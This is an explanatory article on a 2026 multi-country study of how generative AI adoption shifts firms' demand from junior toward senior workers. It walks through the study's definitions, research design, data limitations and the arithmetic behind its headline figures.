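# AI adoption and the demand for junior and senior workers: the 41-country study of 2026

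## What did the study ask, and what do its terms mean?

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) is a study by Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London. They examine which workers gain and which lose when a firm adopts generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the study on September 21, 2026 as a working paper, which economists circulate for criticism and often revise. The authors use 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), so they cover almost two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and more than three years after.

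Labor demand is the amount of each kind of work that firms want to pay for at a given wage. A new technology can both lower and raise it. Suppose an accounting firm buys a tool that does half of its bookkeeping. The firm now needs fewer bookkeeping hours for each client. But if the tool lets it charge less and win more clients, it may end up with as many bookkeepers as before, and with more of the accountants who advise those clients. Comparing staff counts before and after gives only the combined result, so Chandar and Klein Teeselink build a model that separates the two effects. One is the productivity effect, the change in demand for all workers that occurs because AI makes the firm more productive and so able to sell more. The other is a change in task content, the set of tasks done by a given type of worker rather than by a machine or another type of worker.

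The study's main finding is that after a company adopts AI, the junior share of the workforce at its foreign affiliates (subsidiaries and branches outside the headquarters country) falls by 1.9 percentage points relative to comparable affiliates. Most of that change comes from growth in senior employment rather than a fall in junior employment.

The authors state without qualification that the junior share fell. They are less sure about total employment, where they report only "suggestive evidence" of modest growth, and about juniors moving out of the occupations most open to AI, where they write that "our point estimates suggest" it. A point estimate is the single best figure from the data, and it doesn't show how far the true figure might lie to either side. The newspaper headline, with AI adoption "driving hiring", is much firmer than the authors' own wording.

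The question mattered because people at the start of their careers in the United States were struggling even though overall employment had held up. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Yet unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Whether AI had caused this, and how, was in dispute, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* still listed both points as unresolved in November 2026.

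### Junior and senior positions

"Junior" and "senior" refer here to the rank of a position within a firm. Researchers often set the dividing line low. In an earlier American study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, as summarized by Spain's IE University, "junior" covers entry-level and junior-level positions, and "senior" covers everything from associate level upward, so many "senior" workers are only a step or two above the bottom and manage nobody.

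Rank and age overlap but are not the same. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer, for example, starts in a junior position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort workers by age, while two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, sorted new hires by the rank of the role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason why the two groups' results on remote work differ. Findings about young workers are therefore only weak evidence about junior positions, and vice versa.

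The junior share is the percentage of a firm's or affiliate's employees who hold junior positions. Changes in the share are measured in percentage points, so a drop from 30% to 28% is a drop of 2 percentage points, or nearly 7% of the starting share.

In software development, for example, a junior developer spends much of the day writing code and mostly receives tasks that someone else has defined, such as writing the function that checks a password or finding out why a page loads slowly. A senior developer also writes code, but decides how the parts of a system should fit together, reviews the juniors' work and works out with customers what the program is supposed to do. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied multinational firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They found that hiring slowed mainly in the junior technical roles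 with the highest share of coding work, and that demand moved toward more experienced workers and toward roles that combine some coding with broader responsibility for design.

### Labor-saving and labor-expanding

Business Standard quotes Chandar and Klein Teeselink as calling AI "labor saving for junior workers" and "labor expanding for seniors in exposed occupations". A technology is labor-saving for a type of worker if it makes a firm want less of their labor than it would have wanted without the technology, and labor-expanding if it makes the firm want more. A firm can therefore save junior labor without dismissing anyone, by not refilling junior posts when people leave them.

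One tool can have both effects within the same occupation. A coding assistant that writes routine functions does work that used to fill a junior developer's day. It may also make each hour of a senior developer's work more valuable to the firm, because the senior developer has more designs than time to build them.

People often call this second effect "labor-augmenting", which can be confusing because the term has a formal meaning in growth economics. There, it describes technology that multiplies the effective labor in production, as if each worker had become several. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the related word "augmentative" with "complementary" in their own text for this reason. Higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If an assistant lets one developer do the work of two, a firm with a fixed amount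 of software to write needs half as many developers, but a firm whose customers would buy three times as much software at the lower price needs more. "Labor-expanding" refers to the case in which the firm wants more labor.

### AI exposure and AI adoption

AI exposure is how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it. AI adoption is actual use. People often confuse the two in public arguments about AI and jobs, partly because exposure data is far easier to obtain. A researcher can score every occupation without asking any workers or firms.

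The scores usually start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that breaks each occupation into tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used set of scores by Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts as exposed if a language model with the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could at least double productivity in it. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, so an occupation with twenty tasks, twelve of them exposed, scores 0.6.

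Bick and colleagues then set out why such a score can miss actual use. In their model worker *i* uses AI for task *t* only if the productivity gain *g* exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it, χ:

*g*ₜ > χᵢₜ, where χᵢₜ = μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

The first part of the cost, μ, depends on the task and is the same for everyone who does it. For example, an employer may forbid staff to paste confidential records into a chatbot. The second, ξ, depends on the worker and reflects skill, experience with AI or willingness to experiment. The last, ε, covers anything specific to one worker doing one task. An exposure score estimates only the gain, not the costs, and that estimate may be wrong.

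The authors, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard, measured generative AI use directly by surveying nearly 14,000 American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents named their occupation, saw its ten most important tasks, and marked which ones they performed and which ones they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

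Exposure scores only partly predict who uses AI. The authors compared six published scores with actual use. The best explains 53% of the variation in use across occupations, four others explain between about 5% and 50%, and one from 2018, well before ChatGPT, explains less than 1%. The scores are much worse at predicting use by individual workers. Even a worker's detailed occupation accounts for less than 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and the two exposure scores the authors tried at this level account for 8% or 9%.

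Part of the reason is that people who do the same work differ so much in whether they use AI. In about three out of five occupations, fewer than half of the workers use it, and only one occupation in six exceeds 70%. Even among software developers, who are near the top at 78.8%, about one in five do not use it. No single task in the survey reaches 70%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while their colleagues hardly use it. Among workers doing the same task, accounting for each worker's identity raised the share of variation explained from 11% to 44%, whereas age, sex, race and education barely helped.

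The gaps between prediction and use also follow a pattern. These are some of the widest that Bick and colleagues found:

| Occupation | Use predicted from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
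| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Clerical workers use AI far less than their exposure would predict. The authors point to privacy rules, standardized procedures and weak incentives to try it. People with more freedom over how they work tend to use AI more than predicted. Some of these figures come from small groups, because the comparison includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and the figure for construction equipment operators looks implausibly high. The clerical gap is less likely to be due to chance, because it recurs among bank tellers, data entry keyers and insurance claims clerks. Respondents may also overlook AI built into other software, so the authors treat their adoption figures as a lower bound.

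Chandar and Klein Teeselink study adoption by firms, which differs from use by workers. A company that lets a chatbot answer half of its customers' messages has adopted AI, and this directly affects its service staff even if none of them use AI themselves. Estimates of firm adoption also depend heavily on the source. SIEPR reports that about 20% of American firms use AI according to the Census Bureau, while more than half of the clients of Ramp, an expense management company, pay for it. Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms, and a count of firms gives small and large ones the same weight.

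Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer adoption from job advertisements that involve generative AI. This measure captures companies that recruit for work with generative AI, but it is likely to miss those whose employees use a chatbot on their own initiative. They use adoption to compare the affiliates of adopters with other affiliates. They then use exposure to compare occupations within those affiliates, which lets them check whether the seniors whom adopters add work in the jobs that AI could most affect. With exposure alone, they would have to compare, say, programmers with electricians, and anything else that had hit office work since 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

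A high exposure score also does not show whether AI takes work away from people or makes them more useful. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 59.5% of workers who design integrated computer systems use AI for that task, one of the highest rates for any task. The task is more typical of senior developers than of beginners, so senior software work is exposed too. Only evidence on what firms do after adopting AI can settle whether they then want more or less of that work.

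Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms before they adopt it, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters had hired more workers even before GitHub Copilot launched, and that they had larger, more technical and older workforces. A simple comparison would therefore show more experienced staff at the adopters even if the tool had changed nothing.

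## How did the study isolate the effect of adopting AI?

To measure how AI affects a company's staff, Chandar and Klein Teeselink needed to know when the company started using it and who worked there before and after. They infer the adoption date from job postings and identify the staff from employment records. Because the data begin well before ChatGPT appeared, they can see how the mix of junior and senior staff was changing before most companies could have adopted generative AI. The data end in March 2026, so a company that adopted in the middle of 2025 adds less than a year of evidence on what followed. Any evidence on effects three years after adoption comes from the earliest adopters, who may not be typical.

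### How job advertisements reveal adoption

Companies rarely announce when their employees start using a chatbot, but job advertisements have a date, an employer and a description of the work, and some now mention generative AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of American firms, also uses such advertisements. Its author starts with nearly all online job postings in the United States, supplied by the data company Lightcast, and drops those from staffing companies. A posting counts as involving generative AI if it asks for skills with such tools or describes work that uses them. An advertisement for a marketing assistant who will draft product descriptions with a chatbot would count, and so would one for a programmer who will connect a language model to a bank's records.

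A researcher must also decide how many such postings make a company an adopter. If one is enough, a company that recruits 5,000 people a year is far more likely to count as an adopter than one that recruits ten, even if both use AI to the same extent. Companies that recruit heavily are usually growing, so the measure tends to classify growing companies as adopters and makes AI look better for employment than it is. The advertised posts may add to the effect, because if most are for experienced specialists, filling them directly raises senior employment.

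Other errors make the effect of AI look too small. Suppose a company gives all its staff a chatbot and then stops recruiting juniors. If it posts no advertisements that mention AI, the study counts it as a non-adopter. The comparison group then loses juniors because of AI, so the loss at the adopters looks smaller than it is. A company may also use AI for a year before it first advertises for it, and the estimate then misses the part of the effect that falls in the "before" period. Some companies also mention AI in advertisements because it sounds modern but hardly use it, which lowers the estimated effect.

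### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies that adopted AI already differed from those that didn't. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations, to the finances of public companies. Among the U.S. companies, adopters tend to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research and on sales and administration. Such companies might have moved toward experienced staff even without AI.

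In a hypothetical example, two American engineering companies each employ 100 people, 40 of them junior. One wins a large contract, hires 20 experienced engineers for it, and buys an AI tool to handle the extra paperwork. It now has 40 juniors among 120 employees, a junior share of 33%, while the other company's share is still 40%. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that AI reduced the junior share by nearly 7 percentage points, solely by adding senior jobs, when the contract caused the entire change.

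That false result would look like the study's main finding, that the junior share fell mostly because of senior growth. The design therefore has to rule out ordinary business growth above all.

### What an event study adds

An event study follows affiliates of adopters and comparison affiliates over time and measures how the gap between them changes around the date of adoption. In these invented figures for the junior share, the affiliates differ from the start:

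| Years from adoption | Adopter's affiliate | Comparison affiliate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 before | 42% | 40% | +2 |
| 1 before | 41% | 39% | +2 |
| 1 after | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| 2 after | 36% | 37% | −1 |

The event study estimates the effect of AI at 3 points, the change in the gap between the adopter's affiliate and the comparison affiliate from +2 to −1. The adopter's affiliate fell from 41% in the year before adoption to 36%, which would suggest an effect of 5 points, but the comparison affiliate fell by 2 points over the same time without adopting AI. Using only the last row would give an effect of 1 point because it leaves out the gap that existed before adoption.

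With many affiliates, researchers usually estimate an equation of this kind:

*y*ₐₜ = αₐ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ*D*ᵏₐₜ + εₐₜ

Here *y* is the junior share at affiliate *a* in period *t*, α captures the affiliate's permanent characteristics, and λ captures whatever affects all affiliates in that period. *D*ᵏ equals 1 when the affiliate is *k* periods away from adoption and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining noise. Each β is the effect *k* periods from adoption, relative to the period just before adoption. In the table, β is 0 two years before adoption, −2 one year after it and −3 two years after it.

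The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without AI. A flat gap before adoption supports this assumption but can't prove it. In the engineering example, if the contract and the AI tool arrived in the same month, the gap would be flat until then and widen afterward, just as it would if AI were the cause.

The comparison removes the effects of higher interest rates, the spread of remote work and other economy-wide changes only to the extent that they affect both groups equally. With 41 countries, researchers would normally let λ differ between countries, so that they don't mistake the effects of a recession in Brazil for an effect of AI on Brazilian affiliates. Companies that have already adopted AI can also be poor comparisons. If a company adopted in 2023 and its junior share is still falling, comparing it with a company that adopts in 2025 will make the later adopter's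 fall look too small.

### Choosing the comparison affiliates

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the comparison group as "comparable control affiliates". In designs like this, comparable usually means in the same country and industry, of similar size, and on a similar path before the event. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared firms with similar earlier trajectories to test whether firms gain market value after they become more central in the movement of AI specialists between employers.

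In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, found that adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations. They therefore compared each firm with the employment path it was already on, and asked whether adopters fell further behind their own path than non-adopters did. This removes differences in size and past growth. But fast-growing firms often slow down anyway, and if they are also the ones that adopt AI, the slowdown will look like an effect of AI.

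A close match can also create an error, because similar affiliates are more likely to compete for the same people. If an adopter's affiliate in Warsaw hires five senior engineers from a comparison affiliate there, the gap between the two grows by ten, although the adopter added only five and the city gained none. Such hiring would exaggerate the estimated senior growth and fall in the junior share.

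### Why the study looks at foreign affiliates

In the engineering example, the contract affected both the decision to buy AI and the hiring of engineers. Suppose the company also has a subsidiary in Poland that serves Polish customers. If headquarters in Chicago buys an AI tool for the whole group, the subsidiary gets the tool without the contract. A change in the subsidiary's staff is then better evidence of AI's effect than a change in Chicago's staff.

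Researchers study affiliates abroad because local events are unlikely to have caused the group to adopt AI. A Polish subsidiary with 100 employees, for example, seldom drives the technology decisions of a group with 20,000. Researchers can also compare the subsidiary with other foreign-owned businesses in Poland, which face the same labor laws and supply of graduates.

Studying affiliates also helps with the job-advertisement measure. If a company is counted as an adopter because of its advertisements in Chicago, the specialists it hires there do not add to its senior staff in Poland. This weakens the link between recruiting and being counted as an adopter, though a company that is expanding everywhere will still advertise more in both countries.

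### What an instrument adds

An adopting company might still be thriving worldwide and adding senior staff in every country for that reason. An instrument addresses this by using only the part of adoption that is unrelated to the company's performance. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their design an "instrumented event study", but their abstract does not name the instrument. Other research on AI and jobs includes examples of such instruments.

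Raymond and Dillon used the schedules on which companies buy software. Large companies review their software at intervals set well in advance. A company whose review happened to fall soon after GitHub Copilot appeared had an earlier chance to adopt it than one whose review fell much later, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, which covers AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023, instead builds an instrument from historical university hiring networks. The reasoning is that a firm that has long recruited at a particular university can more easily hire people with AI skills if that university happens to train them.

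The arithmetic is simple. Take 1,000 companies with an early software review and 1,000 with a late one. Suppose 60% of the early group adopt AI and 40% of the late group do, and the junior share falls by 0.8 points more in the early group. If the review date affects staff only through AI, the whole 0.8 must come from the extra 20% of companies that adopted because of it:

effect of adoption = difference in outcome ÷ difference in adoption = 0.8 ÷ 0.20 = 4 percentage points

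The 4 points apply only to companies that adopted because of the early review, not to those that would have adopted or refused regardless. Raymond and Dillon therefore report their results for "review-induced adopters". Keen adopters, who probably make the most of the technology, may see larger effects.

The division also magnifies errors. If the early reviewers differ in some other way that lowers their junior share by 0.1 points, and their adoption differs by 20 points, the estimate is off by 0.5 points. If adoption differed by only 2 points, the estimate would be off by 5. An instrument that barely affects adoption can therefore produce a worse estimate than a plain comparison.

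In a study of affiliates, headquarters' decision to adopt AI could serve as an instrument for whether an affiliate uses it. But some affiliates may not receive the tools. If only half do, the average change across all affiliates is half the change at those that do. So if the study's 1.9-point fall is an average over all affiliates of adopting companies, the effect at affiliates that use AI is larger.

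### How else a parent's decision could reach an affiliate

The affiliate design assumes that the parent's adoption affects the affiliate's staff only through AI. This assumption can fail if adoption is related to the subsidiaries' budgets. A company that can afford an ambitious AI program may also give its subsidiaries more money. If an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 seniors spends the extra money on six more seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 37.7%. But an expensive AI program can also leave subsidiaries with less money. If the same affiliate saves money by not replacing four juniors who leave, its junior share falls to 37.5%. Both cases would exaggerate the effect of AI on the junior share, but AI would appear to raise total employment in the first and lower it in the second.

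The study found some evidence against the first case. Senior employment at the adopters' affiliates shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, whereas a bigger budget alone should have added senior staff in many kinds of jobs, including those that AI hardly affects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a prosperous technology group might spend the extra money on software engineers whether or not it adopted AI.

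Companies also move work between countries. Suppose the Polish office employs juniors to process invoices, and headquarters in Chicago starts doing this with AI. The Polish jobs disappear because of AI, so they belong in the estimate, but this doesn't mean that Polish managers who used AI wanted fewer juniors. If the company instead sends the invoices to an office in India, the jobs reappear there, and the loss in Poland overstates the loss to the company. A company that needs money for AI may also move routine work from headquarters to cheaper countries, which would raise junior employment at some affiliates and hide part of AI's effect on it.

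The direction of the bias from reorganizations is harder to predict. A new chief executive may introduce AI and also remove a layer of middle managers across the group. Because those managers count as senior, the measured fall in the junior share would be smaller than the fall AI alone produced. If the executive cuts graduate recruitment instead, the measured fall would be larger. Averaging over many companies reduces this bias only if the reorganizations do not all shift the junior share in the same direction.

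### When the comparison firms use AI too

The job-advertisement measure probably misses many companies. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the executives' firms actively used AI, and that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it.

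This pushes the estimate toward zero. Suppose AI lowers the junior share by 3 points at each firm that uses it, and that all the measured adopters and 69% of the comparison firms use it. The junior share would then fall by 3 points among the adopters and by about 2.1 points in the comparison group, so the study would find an effect of only 0.9 points, less than a third of the real one.

The true dilution is almost certainly milder. The executives answered near the end of the study's period, and fewer firms would have used AI in 2023 or 2024. Four rich countries are also a poor guide to all 41. Most importantly, much of this use is light. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. A company that advertises for people to work with generative AI has probably gone further than one where a few managers use it to edit emails.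 The study is therefore best read as comparing heavier with lighter users of AI, although it classifies each company only as an adopter or a non-adopter. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers also used it more intensively over time, which a single adoption date cannot capture.

Nine in ten of the executives said that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This can be consistent with the clear staffing changes that Chandar and Klein Teeselink found, because Yotzov and colleagues report effects on total employment, and a firm that gained a few seniors and lost a few juniors could truthfully report none. Over the following three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.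 If the executives are right, much of the adjustment will happen after the period that Chandar and Klein Teeselink could observe.

### Reading seniority from employment records

Employment records on this scale often come from online professional profiles, where people list their jobs, employers and dates. Li and colleagues, for example, used about 535 million such records from 58 countries, supplied by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. A record usually describes one job, so a person who has held four jobs accounts for four records.

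Researchers who use data like these generally infer rank from job titles, sometimes with the help of pay or years of experience. "Junior analyst" and "head of sales" are easy to place, but "consultant" can mean a graduate in one firm and a partner in another. Such differences do little harm if they stay fixed, because an event study measures only changes. They become a problem if firms change titles when they adopt AI. A firm that renames its junior programmers "AI engineers" may seem to have lost juniors and gained seniors while employing the same people. Promotions also raise the senior count without any hiring, though they do change the rank of the position.

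Profiles probably under-record juniors, because some have not yet created one and others add a new job only months after starting it. If only half of the juniors appeared in the data for the earlier example of an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 seniors, its recorded junior share would be 25%, not 40%. If it then hired six seniors, the true share would fall by 2.3 percentage points, but the recorded share would fall by only 1.7. Missing juniors would make the measured fall too small, at least where juniors are a minority of the staff. Late updates matter most in the final months of the data, when they can look like a real drop in junior hiring. Their effects cancel out only if late updates are equally common at adopters and comparison affiliates.

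Coverage is also likely to differ between countries, since people in some places and trades rarely keep a professional profile online. Business Standard quotes the study's finding that junior losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". AI may well affect these economies more, but better records could also produce some of this pattern, because gaps and misread job titles in the other countries would blur a real effect there. The Danish economists avoided most of these difficulties by using a government register of every wage payment, which limited them to one country.

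### From multinationals to other firms

Unlike an independent firm of the same size, a multinational's affiliate can use tools that headquarters has already bought and tested, and it can draw on the group's lawyers, engineers and money. It can also add senior staff to serve the group's offices in other countries. Raymond and Dillon's 5,414 firms are also multinationals, so their study doesn't show how independent firms respond to AI. In the Danish data, the employment effects came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, so small firms may respond quite differently from the large groups that Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied.

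## What lies behind the 1.9 percentage point fall in the junior share?

The junior share can fall because a company employs fewer juniors, because it employs more seniors, or both. According to Business Standard, senior employment at companies that adopted AI rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. Employment in computer and mathematical roles, which are among the most exposed to AI, rose by 0.8 percentage points. The article refers to companies in general, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare foreign affiliates of adopters with similar affiliates of other companies, so the figures are best read as differences between the two groups.

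### From headcounts to shares

If a hypothetical affiliate starts with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, a 3% fall in juniors leaves 29.1, and 6.7% growth in seniors brings them to 74.7. The affiliate then has 103.8 employees, and its junior share has fallen from 30% to 28.0%. This drop of about 2 percentage points is close to the estimated 1.9.

Senior growth accounts for about two-thirds of the fall, though the junior decline's part is not negligible. With senior growth alone, the affiliate would have 30 juniors among 104.7 employees, and the share would fall by 1.3 points. With the junior decline alone, it would have 29.1 juniors among 99.1 employees, and the share would fall by 0.6 points. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* also attributes the decline "primarily" to senior employment.

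An affiliate with 70 juniors and 30 seniors would see a similar fall in the junior share, but its total employment would not grow:

| | Mostly senior affiliate | Mostly junior affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 30 → 29.1 | 70 → 67.9 |
| Seniors | 70 → 74.7 | 30 → 32.0 |
| Total employment | 100 → 103.8 | 100 → 99.9 |
| Junior share | 30% → 28.0% | 70% → 68.0% |

The similarity follows from the formula for a share. If *s* is the junior share at the start, *j* the growth of junior employment and *g* the growth of senior employment, then for small changes:

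fall in the junior share ≈ *s*(1 − *s*)(*g* − *j*)

Here *g* − *j* is 6.7 − (−3), or 9.7 points. If the junior share starts at either 30% or 70%, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.21 and the share falls by about 2 points. The fall is 2.4 points at an affiliate that starts with equal numbers of juniors and seniors, where the product is 0.25, and about 0.8 points at one where 10% of employees are junior. Two companies can therefore change their headcounts by the same percentages and report quite different falls in the junior share. The number of juniors per senior is easier to compare, because these headcount changes reduce it by 9% whatever the starting mix.

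Total employment grows under these estimates only if juniors make up less than about 69% of the staff. The study's evidence of modest overall growth would make sense if most affiliates employ more seniors than juniors, which is plausible if "senior" begins only a step or two above entry level. But affiliates differ, so averages of shares and headcounts don't have to be as consistent with each other as the figures in a single example.

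### How precise the estimates are

Neither the abstract nor the news report includes standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. The best guide to precision is therefore the study's wording. It is firm about the fall in the junior share and its main cause, but hedged about overall employment growth and the shift of juniors away from exposed occupations. The study also describes its evidence of productivity gains from AI as only "suggestive".

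It may seem odd that they can be surer of the share than of total employment. The likely reason is that an affiliate that wins or loses a large customer tends to add or cut staff at both ranks. Such swings make each headcount noisy, but they largely cancel out in the share. Suppose that the estimates of junior and senior growth each have a standard error of 2.5 points, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so that when one is too high the other usually is too. The standard error of the gap between them is then

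√(2.5² + 2.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 2.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.6 points

which is smaller than the error of either headcount. For the affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, these invented errors would give the following ranges:

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Senior employment | +6.7% | +1.8% to +11.6% |
| Junior employment | −3.0% | −7.9% to +1.9% |
| Total employment | +3.8% | −0.9% to +8.5% |
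| Senior growth minus junior growth | 9.7 points | 6.6 to 12.8 points |

With errors of this size, the data could provide strong evidence that the mix had moved toward seniors without showing whether total employment had grown or junior employment had fallen. The real errors may be smaller or larger. But the 3% junior decline is the smaller of the two changes in headcount, so chance could more easily have produced it.

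### Which occupations grew

The 0.8-point rise in computer and mathematical employment most likely refers to these roles' share of all staff, because economists normally express a change in headcount as a percentage. If these roles made up 15 of the 100 jobs at the mostly senior affiliate, they would now make up 15.8% of 103.8 jobs, or 16.4 jobs, which is growth of about 9%. At a software company where half the staff already did such work, the same 0.8-point rise would mean growth of only 5% or 6%.

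Business Standard reports that the mix shifted toward seniors within these roles too. The abstract covers exposed occupations more broadly, and there the authors find that seniors moved toward exposed work while juniors may have moved away from it. Suppose that 40% of each group worked in exposed occupations at the start, and that AI adoption raised this to 42% for seniors and lowered it to 38% for juniors. At the affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, the exposed jobs would change like this:

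| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors in exposed occupations | 28 | 31.4 | +12% |
| Seniors in other occupations | 42 | 43.3 | +3% |
| Juniors in exposed occupations | 12 | 11.1 | −8% |
| Juniors in other occupations | 18 | 18.0 | 0% |

A shift of only 2 points would concentrate the whole junior loss in exposed occupations. An average decline of 3% among juniors could then mean a much larger decline for those who write code or prepare accounts, though the study's evidence for the junior shift is weak.

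### How to read the headline figures

At the affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the junior share corresponds to roughly one junior fewer and nearly five seniors more. It doesn't mean that 1.9% of juniors lost their jobs, or that junior employment fell by 1.9%.

The 3% decline is relative to the comparison affiliates, so adopters' affiliates may not employ fewer juniors than they used to. If junior employment grew by 5% at the comparison affiliates and by 1.9% at the adopters' affiliates, the estimated effect would be a 3% fall, even though both groups had added juniors. The estimate would be the same if junior employment fell by 10% at the comparison affiliates and by 12.7% at the adopters' affiliates. The senior gain is also relative, so it could partly reflect cuts that the comparison affiliates made and the adopters' affiliates did not.

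Business Standard says the changes happened "over five years". The data cover roughly that period, but even a company that adopted AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared would have less than three and a half years of data after adoption. Dividing the figures by five therefore doesn't give a valid annual rate.

The same article mentions a 19% shortfall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations, which is much larger than the 3% junior decline, but the two figures measure different things. The 19% comes from comparing occupations, whether or not the employers adopted AI, while the 3% comes from comparing employers and covers junior positions of every kind. The gap between them is therefore not evidence that either figure is wrong.

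### Hiring, promotion and retention

The estimates measure how many people companies employ, not how many they hire. Besides hiring, a company can end up with more seniors by promoting juniors, giving existing staff higher-ranking titles, or keeping seniors who would otherwise have left.

Each promotion removes one junior and adds one senior, which lowers the junior share. If the affiliate with 70 juniors and 30 seniors promotes two people, it has 68 juniors and 32 seniors. Junior employment has fallen by 2.9%, senior employment has risen by 6.7%, and the junior share has fallen by 2 percentage points. These changes almost exactly match all three headline figures, although nobody has joined or left. Giving two juniors senior job titles without changing their work would have the same effect.

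At the affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, two promotions would cut junior employment by 6.7% and raise senior employment by only 2.9%, whereas the estimates show a larger percentage change for seniors than for juniors. To match the estimates, the affiliate would need 4.7 more seniors and 0.9 fewer juniors. Promotions could supply all the new seniors, but only if the affiliate also took on 3.8 juniors to fill most of the gaps they left. With or without promotions, it would end up with 3.8 more people, so it would have to recruit more or lose fewer. Whether adopters expanded or only promoted existing staff therefore depends largely on whether total employment grew, which remains uncertain.

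Promotions linked to AI appear to be common. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 9% reported a promotion or advancement since 2023 that they believed was related to AI, while about 3% said they had lost a job because of it. Another 6% or so had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. Respondents can only guess why their employer promoted them, and an "advancement" may not move someone from a junior to a senior position. Still, promoting two of every 100 employees in the mostly junior affiliate would be enough to reproduce the study's figures, and that is far below the 9% who reported a promotion or advancement in the survey.

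Better retention could also increase the number of seniors without any extra recruitment. Suppose ten of an affiliate's 70 seniors usually leave each year and it recruits ten replacements. If AI makes the work more attractive and only five leave, the same recruitment gives the affiliate 75 seniors a year later. A weak job market might also lead people to stay, but it would affect the comparison affiliates too, so the estimate would largely exclude its effect.

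Researchers can separate these routes with data that follow individuals. Such data show whether a senior engineer was hired from another company or moved up from a junior post at the same affiliate. A change of title with no change in the described duties suggests relabeling, although people often describe their duties too briefly to tell. Job postings offer another check, since a company recruiting more seniors should usually advertise more senior posts.

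Other studies of junior employment have found that companies reduce it mostly by hiring less. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes Hosseini and Lichtinger's American study as finding that junior employment fell relative to senior employment mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. Bonin and colleagues likewise found that Danish adopters reduced employment by hiring less rather than by laying people off.

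A large change in hiring can produce only a small change in employment. Raymond and Dillon found that adopting GitHub Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% after one year but had no detectable effect on separations or the total number of technical staff. These results are compatible because a company recruits only a small part of its workforce in any quarter. If the 30 juniors in the example stay for two years on average, the affiliate must recruit about 15 a year, or nearly four a quarter. The estimated 3% fall is equal to 0.9 juniors. The affiliate would lose that many if it recruited 24% fewer people for one quarter and then went back to replacing everyone who left. Graduates looking for work during that quarter would face a much worse market than a 3% fall suggests.

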